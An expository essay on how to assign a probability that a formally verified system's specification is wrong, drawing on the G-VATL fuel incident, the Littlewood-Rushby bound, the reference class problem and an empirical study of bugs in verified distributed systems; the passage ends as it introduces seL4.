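# Grounding the probability that a verified system's specification is wrong: reference classes and unconceived hazards

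## What does it mean to give a probability that a verified system's specification is wrong?

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets its specification. A system with such a proof is called a verified system. The proof covers every input, whereas testing tries only some. The specification states what the system must do and what its designers assume about its surroundings. It is written in formal logic because a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove.

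Suppose the designers of an airliner want the pilots to know when a fuel tank runs low. Their specification might require a warning light to come on whenever the tank holds less than 1,000 kilograms for more than a minute. The proof then shows that the program meets this requirement for every possible sequence of fuel readings. For the pilots to see the light when they need it, the proof checker also has to work, and the compiler has to preserve the program's meaning when translating it into machine instructions. The processor has to execute those instructions correctly, the unverified code around the program must not interfere, and the specification has to express what the pilots need. Engineers call all of this the trusted computing base. They try to keep it small, though it always includes the specification. John Rushby's *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009) gives the example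 of HOL Light, a theorem prover whose trusted core runs to about 400 lines of code.

Three different errors could keep the low-fuel light from coming on. First, the proof checker may be unsound, meaning that it accepts proofs of false statements, so the program may not meet its specification. Second, an engineer may formalize a good requirement wrongly. For example, the designers may have meant the fuel in each tank, while the formula adds up the fuel in all of them, so the light stays off when a wing tank is empty but the tail tank is full. Third, the formula may correctly express a requirement that was itself wrong, or a requirement may be missing. Perhaps nobody asked for the light to work when the computer that measures the fuel has failed.

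Bad formalization and bad requirements both produce specification errors, in which the specification misstates or omits something that matters, so a system can satisfy it and still do harm. An engineer can look for a bad formalization by comparing the formula with the English requirement, or by trying to derive consequences that should follow from it, but when a requirement is missing there is nothing to compare.

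### The fuel emergency on G-VATL

On 8 February 2005 an Airbus A340-642 (registration G-VATL) was flying from Hong Kong to London with 311 people on board. About 11 hours after take-off one engine lost power, and a few minutes later another began to. The aircraft still had more than 25,000 kilograms of fuel, but the tanks feeding those two engines were empty. The crew opened the valves that let engines share tanks, kept the second engine running and landed at Amsterdam.

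According to the *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (2007), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), fuel had stopped moving between the tanks almost eight hours earlier. Two computers managed the fuel. Each rated its own health, and the healthier one acted as master. Only the master could operate the pumps and valves, and it also sent the fuel warnings. That evening the master lost its command outputs and the data lines that carried its warnings. The other computer should have taken over, but it probably had a worse health rating from earlier faults, so the master kept its role. AAIB could not confirm this because the fault memory kept only the last eight faults of the flight.

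As a backup, separate units measured the fuel level and sent their own low-fuel signal to the warning computers. But the warning computers' program discarded that signal unless both fuel computers had failed, and one of them was still working. The pilots got no warning and first noticed the trouble when the aircraft yawed as the engine ran down.

Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, presents the incident under the heading "Correct but Imperfect Software". Software is correct if it meets its written requirements, and perfect if it never fails in operation, however long it runs, with failure judged by what people really want from it. The backup logic did what its design prescribed, but the design was wrong. A proof that the logic met its requirement would have succeeded, and the tanks would still have emptied.

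The label "correct but imperfect" fits the backup logic and the rule for choosing a master, but not all the software on board. Rushby's slides cite an early AAIB bulletin from 2005, and the full 2007 report also describes a programming mistake. Each fuel computer contained a checking processor that should have shut the computer down when a low-fuel warning failed to go out, but incorrect programming in the installed version had removed that ability.

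A hazard is a condition or course of events that can lead to harm, and an unconceived hazard is one that nobody involved has thought of. The backup logic on G-VATL covered two situations, one where at least one fuel computer works and one where both have failed. It did not cover the case where the master computer had lost its outputs while the other was still working but subordinate. An unconceived hazard like this leaves a gap in the specification because nobody writes or formalizes a requirement for it, and the proof still succeeds. Once the gap was visible, AAIB described the repair in one sentence, recommending that the backup signal always trigger the warning, whatever the state of the fuel computers.

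Regulators had already recognized the danger. In 1987 the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed that airliners carry a low-fuel alert independent of the fuel-measuring system, but it withdrew the proposal in 2002 to await harmonized international rules. European rules already required an independent warning on small aeroplanes and helicopters, though not on large airliners. The hole in the logic is the same whether Airbus's designers considered the case and dismissed it or never considered it. But the difference matters a great deal for estimating how likely such holes are, because a better search could have found a hazard known elsewhere in the industry.

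### The Littlewood-Rushby bridge

Regulators of dangerous systems work with probabilities, and Rushby's 2009 paper reconstructs the best-known figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ flight hours. If ten subsystems each have ten ways of failing catastrophically, and none of these 100 failures is to happen in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testers can measure software failure rates down to roughly 10⁻⁴ by running the software on inputs drawn as they would occur in service. Rushby cites Butler and Finelli's estimate that demonstrating 10⁻⁹ that way could take 114,000 years.

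The makers of critical software concentrate on showing that it is correct, and how this relates to a failure rate remains unclear. The guidelines for airborne software in force in 2009 listed 65 assurance objectives for software whose failure would be hazardous and 66 for software whose failure would be catastrophic. The tolerable failure rate is a hundred times lower for catastrophic failures, at 10⁻⁹ rather than 10⁻⁷, and one extra objective can hardly account for that difference.

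Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability at City University in London, suggested a way across in 2000, and he and Rushby developed it together. An assessor who would never call a program perfect may still concede that it is possibly perfect, and can then attach a probability to the possibility. Call each occasion on which the system has to act a demand. By the rule of total probability, the chance of failure on a randomly chosen demand splits in two:

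P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect)

Perfect software never fails, so the first product is zero. For the second, make the most pessimistic assumption available, that imperfect software fails on every demand, which sets P(fails | imperfect) to 1. What remains is

P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect)

Correctness work bears on the probability of imperfection, which is therefore an upper limit on the probability of failure that regulators ask about. An assessor who can also estimate how often an imperfect version would fail can multiply the two probabilities to get a tighter upper limit. In Rushby's example, the operators of a nuclear protection system traditionally test it to 10⁻⁴ and claim nothing from verification. If verification could justify a probability of imperfection of 1 in 10, testing to 10⁻³ would deliver the same assurance for much less money.

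The derivation depends on the word "perfect". If it said "correct" instead, the first product would no longer be zero, because correct software can fail, as the backup logic on G-VATL did. The inequality therefore holds only if P(imperfect) includes the chance that the requirements were wrong.

### Chance and belief

Statisticians distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which is in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what a person doesn't know. Uncertainty about the next toss of a coin is aleatory, because nobody can predict the result even if they know the coin is fair. Uncertainty about whether the coin is fair is epistemic, and a person can reduce it by tossing the coin many times.

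The inequality above belongs to the first kind. Rushby interprets P(imperfect) as a chance in the world by imagining all the software that comparable engineering might have produced for the same problem and taking the fraction that is imperfect. Nobody can count that population, because there is only one actual program, which is either perfect or not. But an assessor can form a belief about the fraction using evidence from the proof, the tests and the development history.

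In the full treatment, the assessor holds a joint distribution over two unknowns, the probability of imperfection and the probability that an imperfect system fails. The probability of failure is the average of their product under that distribution. If the assessor's beliefs about the two are independent, this is the product of their averages. Often they are not independent, since how badly a system fails may well depend on what is wrong with it. Setting the second unknown to 1 avoids the problem but gives a looser bound.

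When an assessor gives 1 in 10,000 as the probability that a specification is wrong, the figure expresses a degree of belief based on certain evidence. Two assessors with the same documents can reach different figures without either making an arithmetic mistake. That does not make the figure arbitrary, but arithmetic alone can't justify it. Something in the evidence has to explain why the probability is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100.

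### Rushby's figures

Rushby's paper does propose figures, for a system in which a complex channel does the work and a simple, formally verified channel can bring the system to a safe state. Whether the simple channel has a flaw does not vary from one demand to the next. Once the complex channel's chance of failing is fixed, learning that the simple channel has a flaw does not change that chance, so the two probabilities multiply. If the complex channel fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and the simple channel has a 1 in 10,000 probability of imperfection, the whole system's probability of failing on a demand is at most 1 in 100 million.

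Rushby compares the verified channel's allowance of 1 in 10,000 with estimates for each source of error. He thinks that after careful challenges to the formal statements, such as proving things that ought to follow from them, an assessor could plausibly assign a probability "on the order of" 10⁻⁴ to wrong formalization. He assigns a similar figure to incompleteness, meaning whatever the formal analysis does not reach. For example, an engineer may mistranslate a verified design into C code by hand, or the chip may round a square root that is exact in the logic. He assigns 10⁻⁵ or less to an unsound verification tool. He leaves out contradictory specifications, from which one can prove anything, because engineers can rule them out by exhibiting a model that satisfies the specification. The figures add up to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, about twice the allowance, but the excess hardly matters because they are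 meant as orders of magnitude.

Rushby bases the ranking on what he calls personal experience, and he offers some facts to support it. When researchers ran mechanized analysis on a number of specifications in the notation Z, most had flaws. Other people found flaws in some of his own specifications, though none that invalidated a theorem he had claimed. He knows of no false theorem that escaped from a major verification system and did damage. These facts are decent support for worrying more about formalization than about tools, but weak support for the proposed probabilities. Most of the unchallenged specifications had flaws, while the proposed figure for challenged ones is 1 in 10,000, and nobody had counted how often a specification that survived such challenges was still wrong.

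The figures also change with the target. In *What Is Software Assurance?*, a talk that covers the same ground, Rushby considers a system that needs a probability of imperfection of only 10⁻³, and his figures are 10⁻³, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, each ten times larger. He himself asks, "Why 10⁻³ and not 10⁻² or 10⁻⁴?" and calls for a basis for such estimates.

### The missing term

Wrong requirements have no figure at all. Yet Rushby describes them as apparently the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems, and his 2013 talk goes further: every aircraft incident due to software had its root cause in flawed requirements, and none in a defect of implementation. (The programming mistake on G-VATL sits awkwardly with this, although AAIB did not list it among the four causal factors.)

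His reason for the exclusion is that verified software of this sort is small, guards against failures elsewhere, and takes its requirements directly from the safety case, the structured argument that the whole system is acceptably safe. Errors in those requirements, he writes, "reflect flaws in the safety case and invalidate far more than the software". Doubt about the safety case extends to the certification that rests on it, so he places such errors outside the scope of formal verification. He adds that they are not unique to formal methods.

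This division of labour is reasonable, because someone checking a proof should not have to answer for the whole aircraft. But someone else then has to account for the doubt, and the sum without it is no longer a probability of imperfection in the sense that the inequality requires. Simple backups can have the same problem. The low-fuel signal on G-VATL was one, and the fault was in the rule for when to heed it. Rushby himself lists the incident as a monitor failure.

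What happens if wrong requirements go back in? In a single verified channel their probability simply adds to the rest. With two channels it does more damage, because both may inherit the same misunderstanding, and then multiplying the channels' probabilities gives no protection. The framework has a place for this. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on the method, puts misunderstood requirements into a common-cause term C, the probability that something defeats both channels together. The system's probability of failure becomes

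C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B imperfect)

where A is the complex channel and B the verified one. The chapter takes 10⁻⁵ for C and 10⁻³ for each channel, and gets about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Ten elevenths of that is C. And the value of C is no measurement. It is a claim limit from the British nuclear industry, the lowest probability of common-cause faults that an applicant may claim.

The table below applies the same calculation to Rushby's 2009 figures. The values in the left column are illustrative, and the table assumes that a wrong requirement makes both channels fail on every demand.

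| Probability that the requirements are wrong | Failure per demand, verified channel alone (at most) | Failure per demand, both channels (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| left out | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻² |

Even a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrong requirements makes the two-channel figure nearly 500 times worse. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the figures for formalization, incompleteness and tools barely matter.

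The assumption behind the table may be far too harsh. The logic on G-VATL was wrong on every flight, but it did harm only when one computer lost its outputs and the other could not take over. A smaller factor for P(fails | imperfect) would lower the numbers in the table. But to choose that factor, an assessor has to know how often the circumstances that expose the flaw arise, and for a flaw that nobody has identified, this is no easier to judge than whether the flaw exists.

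An assessor would naturally estimate the probability that a system's specification is wrong from how often similar systems turned out to have wrong specifications. The systems counted are the reference class, and the frequency among them is the base rate. It is not obvious which systems to count. Aircraft software in general has a long record, but little of it comes with a proof. Researchers have found flaws in some verified systems, but a flaw found in research is not the same as a failure in service. Different reference classes could give different probabilities for the same system.

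The other difficulty, unconceived hazards, would remain even if everyone agreed on the reference class. An assessor can judge whether the specification deals with a known hazard, but has nothing to examine if nobody has conceived of the hazard. Rushby concedes in a 2013 talk that "there seems no way to prove we do have all the hazards", and concludes that a safety argument needs some measure of confidence that the list is complete. He is much less definite about whether that measure can be a probability, and what evidence could determine its size, than about the inequality that depends on it.

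## Why does the probability change with the class of past systems chosen?

Suppose a small company builds a pump controller for a chemical plant. The controller reads the pressure in the outlet pipe and stops the pump when the pressure gets too high. The company has proved that the controller's program meets its specification, and a safety assessor now has to judge how likely it is that the specification contains an error.

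The assessor has records of 200 pieces of safety-critical software. In 40 of them somebody eventually found a specification error. Sixty of the 200 came with a formal proof, and 6 of those 60 had flawed specifications. Of the 60, 25 were monitors, programs that watch other equipment and step in when something goes wrong, and only 1 of the 25 had a flaw. The company also has four earlier verified systems to its name. None of them was a monitor, none appears among the 200, and nobody has found a flaw in any of them. (The counts are fictional, and they ignore the awkward fact that a flaw enters a record only when someone finds it.)

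| Class the controller belongs to | Flawed | Estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safety-critical software | 40 of 200 | 20% | 25% |
| Formally verified software | 6 of 60 | 10% | 19% |
| Verified monitors | 1 of 25 | 4% | 18% |
| The company's own work | 0 of 4 | 0% | 53% |

The last column gives the highest underlying rate at which a record this good would still occur by chance one time in twenty. If each of the company's own specifications has probability p of being flawed, the probability that four in a row are good is (1 − p)⁴, which falls to 0.05 when p is about 0.53. The company could therefore be getting half its specifications wrong and still have four good ones in a row.

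All four rows are true of the same controller. An assessor who reports 20% and a colleague who reports 4% have both divided correctly.

### Venn's problem

The English logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that any individual thing has countless properties and therefore belongs to countless classes. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach discussed the difficulty this creates in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), and philosophers now call it the reference class problem. It most obviously affects frequentists, who define a probability as the frequency of an outcome in a class. On their view, this controller's specification has no probability of being wrong until someone chooses a class.

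The rival interpretations of probability also face this problem, though philosophers often treat it as an objection to frequentism alone. On the classical interpretation, which grew out of games of chance, one lists the equally possible cases and counts the share in which the outcome occurs. If the list is "right" and "wrong", the controller's specification has a probability of 1/2 of being wrong. If "wrong" is split into bad formalization, a wrong requirement and a missing requirement, the probability is 3/4. The logical interpretation treats probability as the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, so the answer depends on which evidence is included. Even if all the known evidence is included, someone has to decide how much weight to give a class of 25 monitors relative to a class of four systems by the same people. The propensity interpretation treats probability as the tendency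 of a kind of set-up to produce an outcome. Here the set-up is a way of developing software, and one has to choose which of its features define the kind.

Subjectivists require only that a person's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability, but the assessor's figure in the Littlewood-Rushby method, though subjective, still needs support from the evidence. The natural support is a frequency, which again requires the assessor to choose a class. The same argument has arisen in medicine, where Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors interpret probabilities for individual patients as credences, or degrees of belief, because this avoids some of the problems. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that Fuller misidentifies the difficulty, which lies in deciding which objective considerations to use.

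The probability of a flaw is 10% given that a system is verified and 4% given that it is a verified monitor. These figures don't contradict each other, because they are conditional on different facts. But that doesn't settle which probability the assessor should report, and the regulator wants one figure for one controller.

### Programs that nobody wrote

The probability of imperfection has its own reference class, the software that Rushby imagines comparable processes producing for the same problem. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, make this precise by treating a program as a random draw from the set of all programs. The problem and the methods of development and assurance determine how likely each program is to come up. Give a program the value 1 if it is imperfect for this problem and 0 if it is perfect. Then

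P(imperfect) = Σ (chance of drawing the program) × (its value, 0 or 1)

with the sum running over all programs.

This definition is sound, but someone has to supply the chances to get a number from it. If we hold fixed everything about the pump controller's development, including who worked on it and what occurred to them, the class contains only the one program that exists, and the probability is 0 or 1. If we hold fixed only that competent engineers followed a recognized standard, the class grows to something like the 200 systems in the assessor's records. How much to hold fixed depends on what "comparable" means, which the definition doesn't specify.

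For specification errors, the meaning of "the same problem" matters even more. Suppose the company received a written requirement to stop the pump above 8 bar, but the pipe can withstand only 7 bar. If the problem is to meet that written requirement, every imagined team receives it and writes an imperfect program, so imagining more teams does not reveal the mistake. If the problem is to keep the pipe from bursting, the imagined teams write their own requirements. Some choose 8 bar and some choose 6, so the fraction of imperfect programs reflects how often engineers get such a limit wrong.

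Littlewood and Rushby treat uncertainty about the specification partly as chance and partly as belief. Their analysis of chance assumes that the system's critical safety properties are right, or "what they should have been", so a program can count as imperfect if its formal specification misstates them. They treat doubt about the properties themselves as part of the assessor's beliefs and include it in the common-cause term C. They think 10⁻⁷ could be plausible for C but settle on the claim limit of 10⁻⁵. The imagined population can therefore give a frequency for bad formalization, but not for wrong top-level requirements.

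In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment that came fairly close to sampling systems that were never built. Students had independently written 27 programs from one specification. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases, and six never failed, so at least 21 of the 27, or 78%, were imperfect. This is an observed frequency, but for a class of student programs without proofs. And because all 27 programmers worked from the same specification, an error in it would not have shown up as a difference between the programs that passed and those that failed. To catch such errors, an experimenter would have to describe the chemical plant to 27 teams, let each write its own requirements, and then know better than all of them what the right requirements were.

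Even a good sample of past systems would not establish the probability for the controller. Littlewood and Rushby write that engineers usually know little about how much a development method improves software on average, and "generally nothing at all" about what it contributes to a particular system, because one system can be far from the average. They conclude that knowing the process is of limited use in estimating a system's reliability. This is hard to reconcile with a definition in which the process largely determines the probability.

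Littlewood and Rushby are more hopeful later in the same paper. Airlines have long used software developed to the stricter levels of the airborne guidelines for functions that require failure rates of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and they take this history as support for very low probabilities of imperfection. But this too is an argument from a reference class, one made up mostly of unverified software. The history is also a record of failures, and a program can be imperfect for a long time without failing, as the low-fuel logic on G-VATL was. In their worked example they choose 10⁻² as the verified channel's probability of imperfection, which they call very conservative, and they admit that nobody yet has experience of assessing such probabilities.

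### Choosing the narrowest class

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This favors verified software over software in general, since the controller is verified and the difference evidently matters. His advice is less clear about how many cases make statistics reliable. The estimated probability that the specification is wrong is 20% if the assessor requires at least 100 cases, 10% if 50 are enough, 4% if 20 are enough, and 0% if four are enough, which would mean that the specification cannot be wrong.

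The advice also fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other, as with the company's earlier systems and the verified monitors. Their overlap, monitors built by this company, has one member, the new controller. In such cases, Reichenbach advised making no judgement until more information about the overlap is available. Here that would mean waiting for the company to build more monitors.

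Later philosophers refined the rule under the name of direct inference, the step from a frequency in a class to a probability for one of its members. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* reduces Reichenbach's theory to two principles. The first is that if a person justifiably believes that a fraction u of a class has some property, and that a thing belongs to the class, they have a defeasible reason, one that further information can override, to give that thing a probability u of having the property. The second, which the philosopher John Pollock called subset defeat, is that this reason is overridden if the person also justifiably believes that the thing belongs to a smaller class, inside the first, in which the fraction is different. This is why the pump controller's probability changes from 20% to 10%, and then to 4%, as the class narrows.

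Subset defeat needs a restriction on which classes count. The pump controller and the six verified systems known to be flawed form a class inside the class of verified systems. At least 6 of its 7 members are flawed, so the rule would replace 10% with at least 86%. No one should accept this result, yet a similarly contrived class exists for every controller and every property. Thorn calls such classes gerrymandered and notes that earlier theories postponed the problem by requiring "projectable" properties, those suitable for generalizing, without explaining which properties qualify. He proposes his own criteria for a relevant statistic.

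The smallest class contains only the controller, so its frequency of flaws is either 0 or 1, without telling us which. A rule that always preferred the narrower class would always select this uninformative one. The philosopher Henry Kyburg's remedy was to state each frequency as a range and let a narrower class override a wider one unless the wider one's range lies entirely within the narrower one's. The class of one has the range 0 to 1, which contains every other range, so it overrides nothing.

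Kyburg's rule can be tried on the assessor's records, taking for each class the range that leaves out 5% at either end:

- all safety-critical software, 15% to 25%
- verified software, 4% to 19%
- verified monitors, 0.2% to 18%
- the company's own work, 0% to 53%

The company's range contains the range for verified software, so the four clean systems change nothing, which seems right. The range for verified software does not contain the range for software in general, so the assessor uses verified software instead. The assessor then moves to monitors, but only because the upper end of their range, before rounding, is 17.6%, while the upper end for verified software is 18.8%. Had a second monitor been flawed, the monitors' range would have run from about 1% to 23%, and the assessor would have had to go back to verified software. The rule gives a definite answer, but an unreliable one, because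 a single flaw can change which class it selects.

Thorn argues that Kyburg's and Pollock's conditions are both too permissive, because they allow some direct inferences that should be rejected. When classes overlap, he thinks a range is sometimes reasonable. Suppose we know only that 60% of small dogs and 40% of boarhounds live to twelve. A dachshund belongs to both groups, so the probability that it lives to twelve is between 40% and 60%. The same reasoning would give a range of 0% to 4% for the controller, but only if we treated 0 of 4 as a known frequency.

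### Splitting and pooling the record

Edward Cheng, an American law professor, proposed handing the choice of class to statistics in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009). One of his cases is Charles Shonubi, whom customs officers caught in New York with heroin in his body after several earlier trips from Nigeria. To sentence him, the court had to estimate how much he had carried in all, and the government used the loads of other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. Shonubi was also a toll collector, so why not use toll collectors? Cheng's reply is that choosing a class amounts to choosing a statistical model, a problem for which statisticians already have tools. He recommends the Akaike information criterion,

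AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of rates the model estimates and L is the probability of the observed record under those rates. Lower is better. Splitting the record into finer classes always fits it at least as well, and the first term charges for each split.

On the assessor's 200 systems, a model with a single flaw rate scores 202.2, where lower is better. A model with separate rates for verified and unverified software scores 198.2, which is clearly better. Splitting the verified software further into monitors and everything else gives a score of 198.3. Statisticians usually treat a gap of less than 2 as little evidence either way, so the last two models are practically tied, yet they give the controller flaw probabilities of 10% and 4% respectively. Averaging these, weighted by the models' scores, gives about 7%.

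The method gives a clearer answer about the company's own record. Giving the company its own rate makes the score worse by 1.2 than counting its four systems among the verified ones. Counting them there gives 6 flawed systems in 64, or 9.4%, which is less than one percentage point below the rate without them. A change that small is about right, because a company no better than average for verified software would still have a 66% chance of four clean systems in a row.

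Cheng's method can compare only the divisions that someone has proposed, using features that someone recorded. If specifications go wrong mainly when the engineers have never visited the plant, and nobody recorded who visited, the scores won't show this pattern. The criterion is also an approximation that works best on large samples, and a class with only one flaw is a small sample.

Full pooling treats the company's four systems as though strangers had built them, and using the company's record alone ignores everyone else. Partial pooling is a compromise, in which the company's estimate starts at the general rate and moves toward its own record as that record grows. In a simple version,

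estimate = (m × 10% + flaws in the company's systems) / (m + number of the company's systems)

where m is the number of systems that the general record is worth as evidence about this particular company. With m = 60 the answer is 9.4% again. With m = 10 it is 7.1%, with m = 4 it is 5%, and with m = 1 it is 2%.

The value of m should be large if companies are about equally good at writing specifications, and small if their ability varies widely. A statistician would normally estimate that variation from the data, which takes many companies with several verified systems each. If most of the 60 came from companies that built one or two, the record holds very little information about m, and the assessor has to choose it. Choosing m gives others a number they can dispute, which calling 25 monitors "adequate" does not.

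### Predicting in bulk

Insurers seem untroubled by the reference class problem. They can't know the true probability that a particular customer will die next year, but they make thousands of such predictions and check them against what happens. Computer scientists have proved a result that partly explains why the problem seems not to trouble insurers.

Suppose two models assign probabilities to many cases and differ by more than ε on more than a fraction ε of them. These cases split into two groups, according to which model gives the higher probability, and at least one group holds a fraction ε/2 or more of all cases. Within that group the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so whatever the true rate of the outcome is, one model must miss it by more than ε/2. Correcting that model on the group reduces its average squared error by an amount of order ε³. Since squared error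 cannot fall below zero, repeated corrections must stop after on the order of 1/ε³ rounds. By then the two models nearly agree on nearly all cases, and both are at least as accurate as at the start.

The argument is sound and does ease the problem for hospitals and insurers, but it needs a lot of data. Getting agreement within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence and fairly good models at the start, takes roughly 34,000 cases, and the pump assessor has 60 verified systems.

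The assessor's two leading models give the monitors different probabilities, 10% and 4%. One flaw in 25 rules out neither, because a true rate of 10% would produce one flaw or none in such a sample about 27% of the time. A test with an 80% chance of telling the two rates apart, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, would need about 120 verified monitors, nearly five times as many as are on record. Waiting for more data may not help, because a wrong specification can go undiscovered for decades, whereas the hospital learns within weeks whether a patient came back. The proof also holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. And it limits only how often two models can disagree, so even with plenty of data the pump controller could be among the few cases on which they still do.

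### A very wide class

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg went to the opposite extreme in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Their subject was calculations of tiny risks with enormous stakes, such as the risk that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a global catastrophe. An expert who calculates such a risk gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

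P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The rule of total probability that gives the Littlewood-Rushby bound for software also applies to an argument about risk. Suppose an expert's argument puts the risk of disaster at 10⁻⁹, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed. If the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is above one in a million, the possibility of a flaw adds more than 10⁻⁹ to the total risk. If it is well above one in a million, the expert's figure hardly affects the total.

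An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model of the problem is wrong, or its calculation contains a mistake. A machine-checked proof nearly eliminates calculation mistakes. Bad formalization corresponds roughly to a wrong model, and misunderstanding what the plant needs corresponds to a wrong theory.

Ord and his colleagues estimated P(not A) from how often journals retract scientific papers in general. The raw rate in MEDLINE, the main database of biomedical research, is about 6 in 100,000. Widely read journals retract a larger share of their papers, presumably because more people check them. Adjusting for this raises the estimated share of papers that deserve retraction to the order of 1 in 1,000 or higher.

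The class is far too wide. A biomedical paper and a safety argument for a pump have little in common beyond being arguments. Journals retract papers for fraud as well as error, and they leave many wrong papers unretracted. The assessor can't tell whether the class gives too high or too low a probability, because few papers receive the scrutiny that a formal proof requires, but the people who write a safety case have a product to sell. If the assessor used 1 in 1,000 for the pump controller, the probability would be a hundred times lower than the 10% from verified software, which is a much closer match.

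A wide class is more useful for challenging claims of very small probabilities. Someone who asserts a probability of 10⁻⁹ needs a reason to think the argument behind it is a million times more reliable than an ordinary published one, and this challenge stands even if the 1 in 1,000 error rate for published arguments is off by a factor of 100. Rushby's suggestion of about 10⁻⁴ for formal statements that have survived careful challenges implies that such statements are wrong about a tenth as often as scientific papers. That may well be true, since hardly any paper has to survive automated attempts to derive false consequences from it. But the evidence would have to come from verified systems whose specifications somebody went back and examined.

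## What does the record of verified systems show, and how far does it reach?

Few researchers have looked for remaining flaws in systems with finished proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) did so for three systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, and knew of no earlier study that covered more systems.

A distributed system runs on several computers that must agree about shared data even when machines crash and messages get lost or arrive twice. IronFleet and Verdi each make a group of servers behave like a single server. Chapar stores data under a weaker guarantee, that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. All three were research prototypes of 20,000 to 54,000 lines with machine-checked proofs.

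The researchers read the code, specifications and documentation to identify the developers' assumptions, then tried to make those assumptions fail. They used a fuzzer, which deliberately duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and returned errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They spent more than eight months searching for mistakes in the protocols, the rules the servers follow to reach agreement.

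The researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's server, for example, was written as if every request would arrive in one piece, and it could crash when one arrived in two. Three bugs were in the verification tools, though the researchers mention four in one place and list three. In IronFleet, a build program read only the first of the verifier's messages, so if the prover crashed, the build program reported success for any program, even one that asserted something false. The other two bugs were in specifications.

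One year of bug reports for four unverified systems in real use included 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. Still, eight months without a protocol bug in the verified systems is good evidence that proofs work for whatever the specification covers.

One crash occurred in code generated from the verified part of Verdi. When a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, a function in the leading server recursed until it ran out of memory. The proof did not cover memory use. The researchers classified this as a shim-layer bug, but it could equally count as a missing requirement.

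### Two specification bugs, or none

Fonseca and colleagues call the IronFleet specification bug I1. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, so the server may receive the same request twice. If the request is to add one to a counter, the server should still add one only once. IronFleet's server ignored repeats, but the specification didn't require it to. The researchers turned off this check by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a single request to take the counter to any value.

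IronFleet's developers had already known about this gap and denied that it was an error. Their specification promised linearizability, roughly that the group of servers behaves like one, and they did not take this to include carrying out each request exactly once. The application running on top could remove repeats. They added a comment to the source code to make the limit clear. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, classifies the case as "specification ambiguity". Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug because applications generally expect the stronger guarantee, and they admit that they did not notice at first that it was missing.

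The Chapar bug, C4, was in an example application where one user uploads a photo and then posts a message about it. The developers had written an assertion to check that anyone who sees the message can also see the photo. But the assertion tested for the message instead of the photo, inside a branch that ran only when the message was there, so it could never fail. The developers agreed to fix it.

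How many of the three systems had a wrong specification? The raw fractions, such as 0 of 3, make poor probabilities when the sample is so small. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a standard correction. Suppose that, before looking, every underlying rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After finding k flawed systems among n, the average rate, weighted by how well each rate fits the evidence, is

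(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The effect is to add one flawed and one sound imaginary system to the real ones.

| What counts as a flaw | Systems with one | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Any flaw in the trusted computing base | 3 of 3 | 0.8 |
| I1 and C4 | 2 of 3 | 0.6 |
| I1 only, since C4 is in an example application | 1 of 3 | 0.4 |
| Neither, since IronFleet's developers knew of the gap and accepted it | 0 of 3 | 0.2 |

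The estimate ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, though everyone involved agrees on what the programs do. The disagreement is about what to count in the systems, not about which systems belong in the reference class, since every row uses the same three. The two imaginary systems also make up two fifths of the evidence because there are only three real ones, so none of the estimates is very reliable.

Neither I1 nor C4 made a running server return a wrong answer. A specification error lets a bad program pass verification, but the program that passed may still be correct. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component fails only if the program has a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a matching gap. This protects against specification errors when programmers know what they want independently of the formal text, as IronFleet's did, but not when they take the requirement from the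 specification, as seems to have happened with the low-fuel logic on G-VATL. So the probability that a specification is wrong can be much higher than the probability that the program also contains the mistake, or about the same, depending on how the programmers worked.

### Long records: seL4 and CompCert

The operating-system kernel seL4 has the strongest service record. A kernel is the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and processor. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since its developers completed the proof in 2009.

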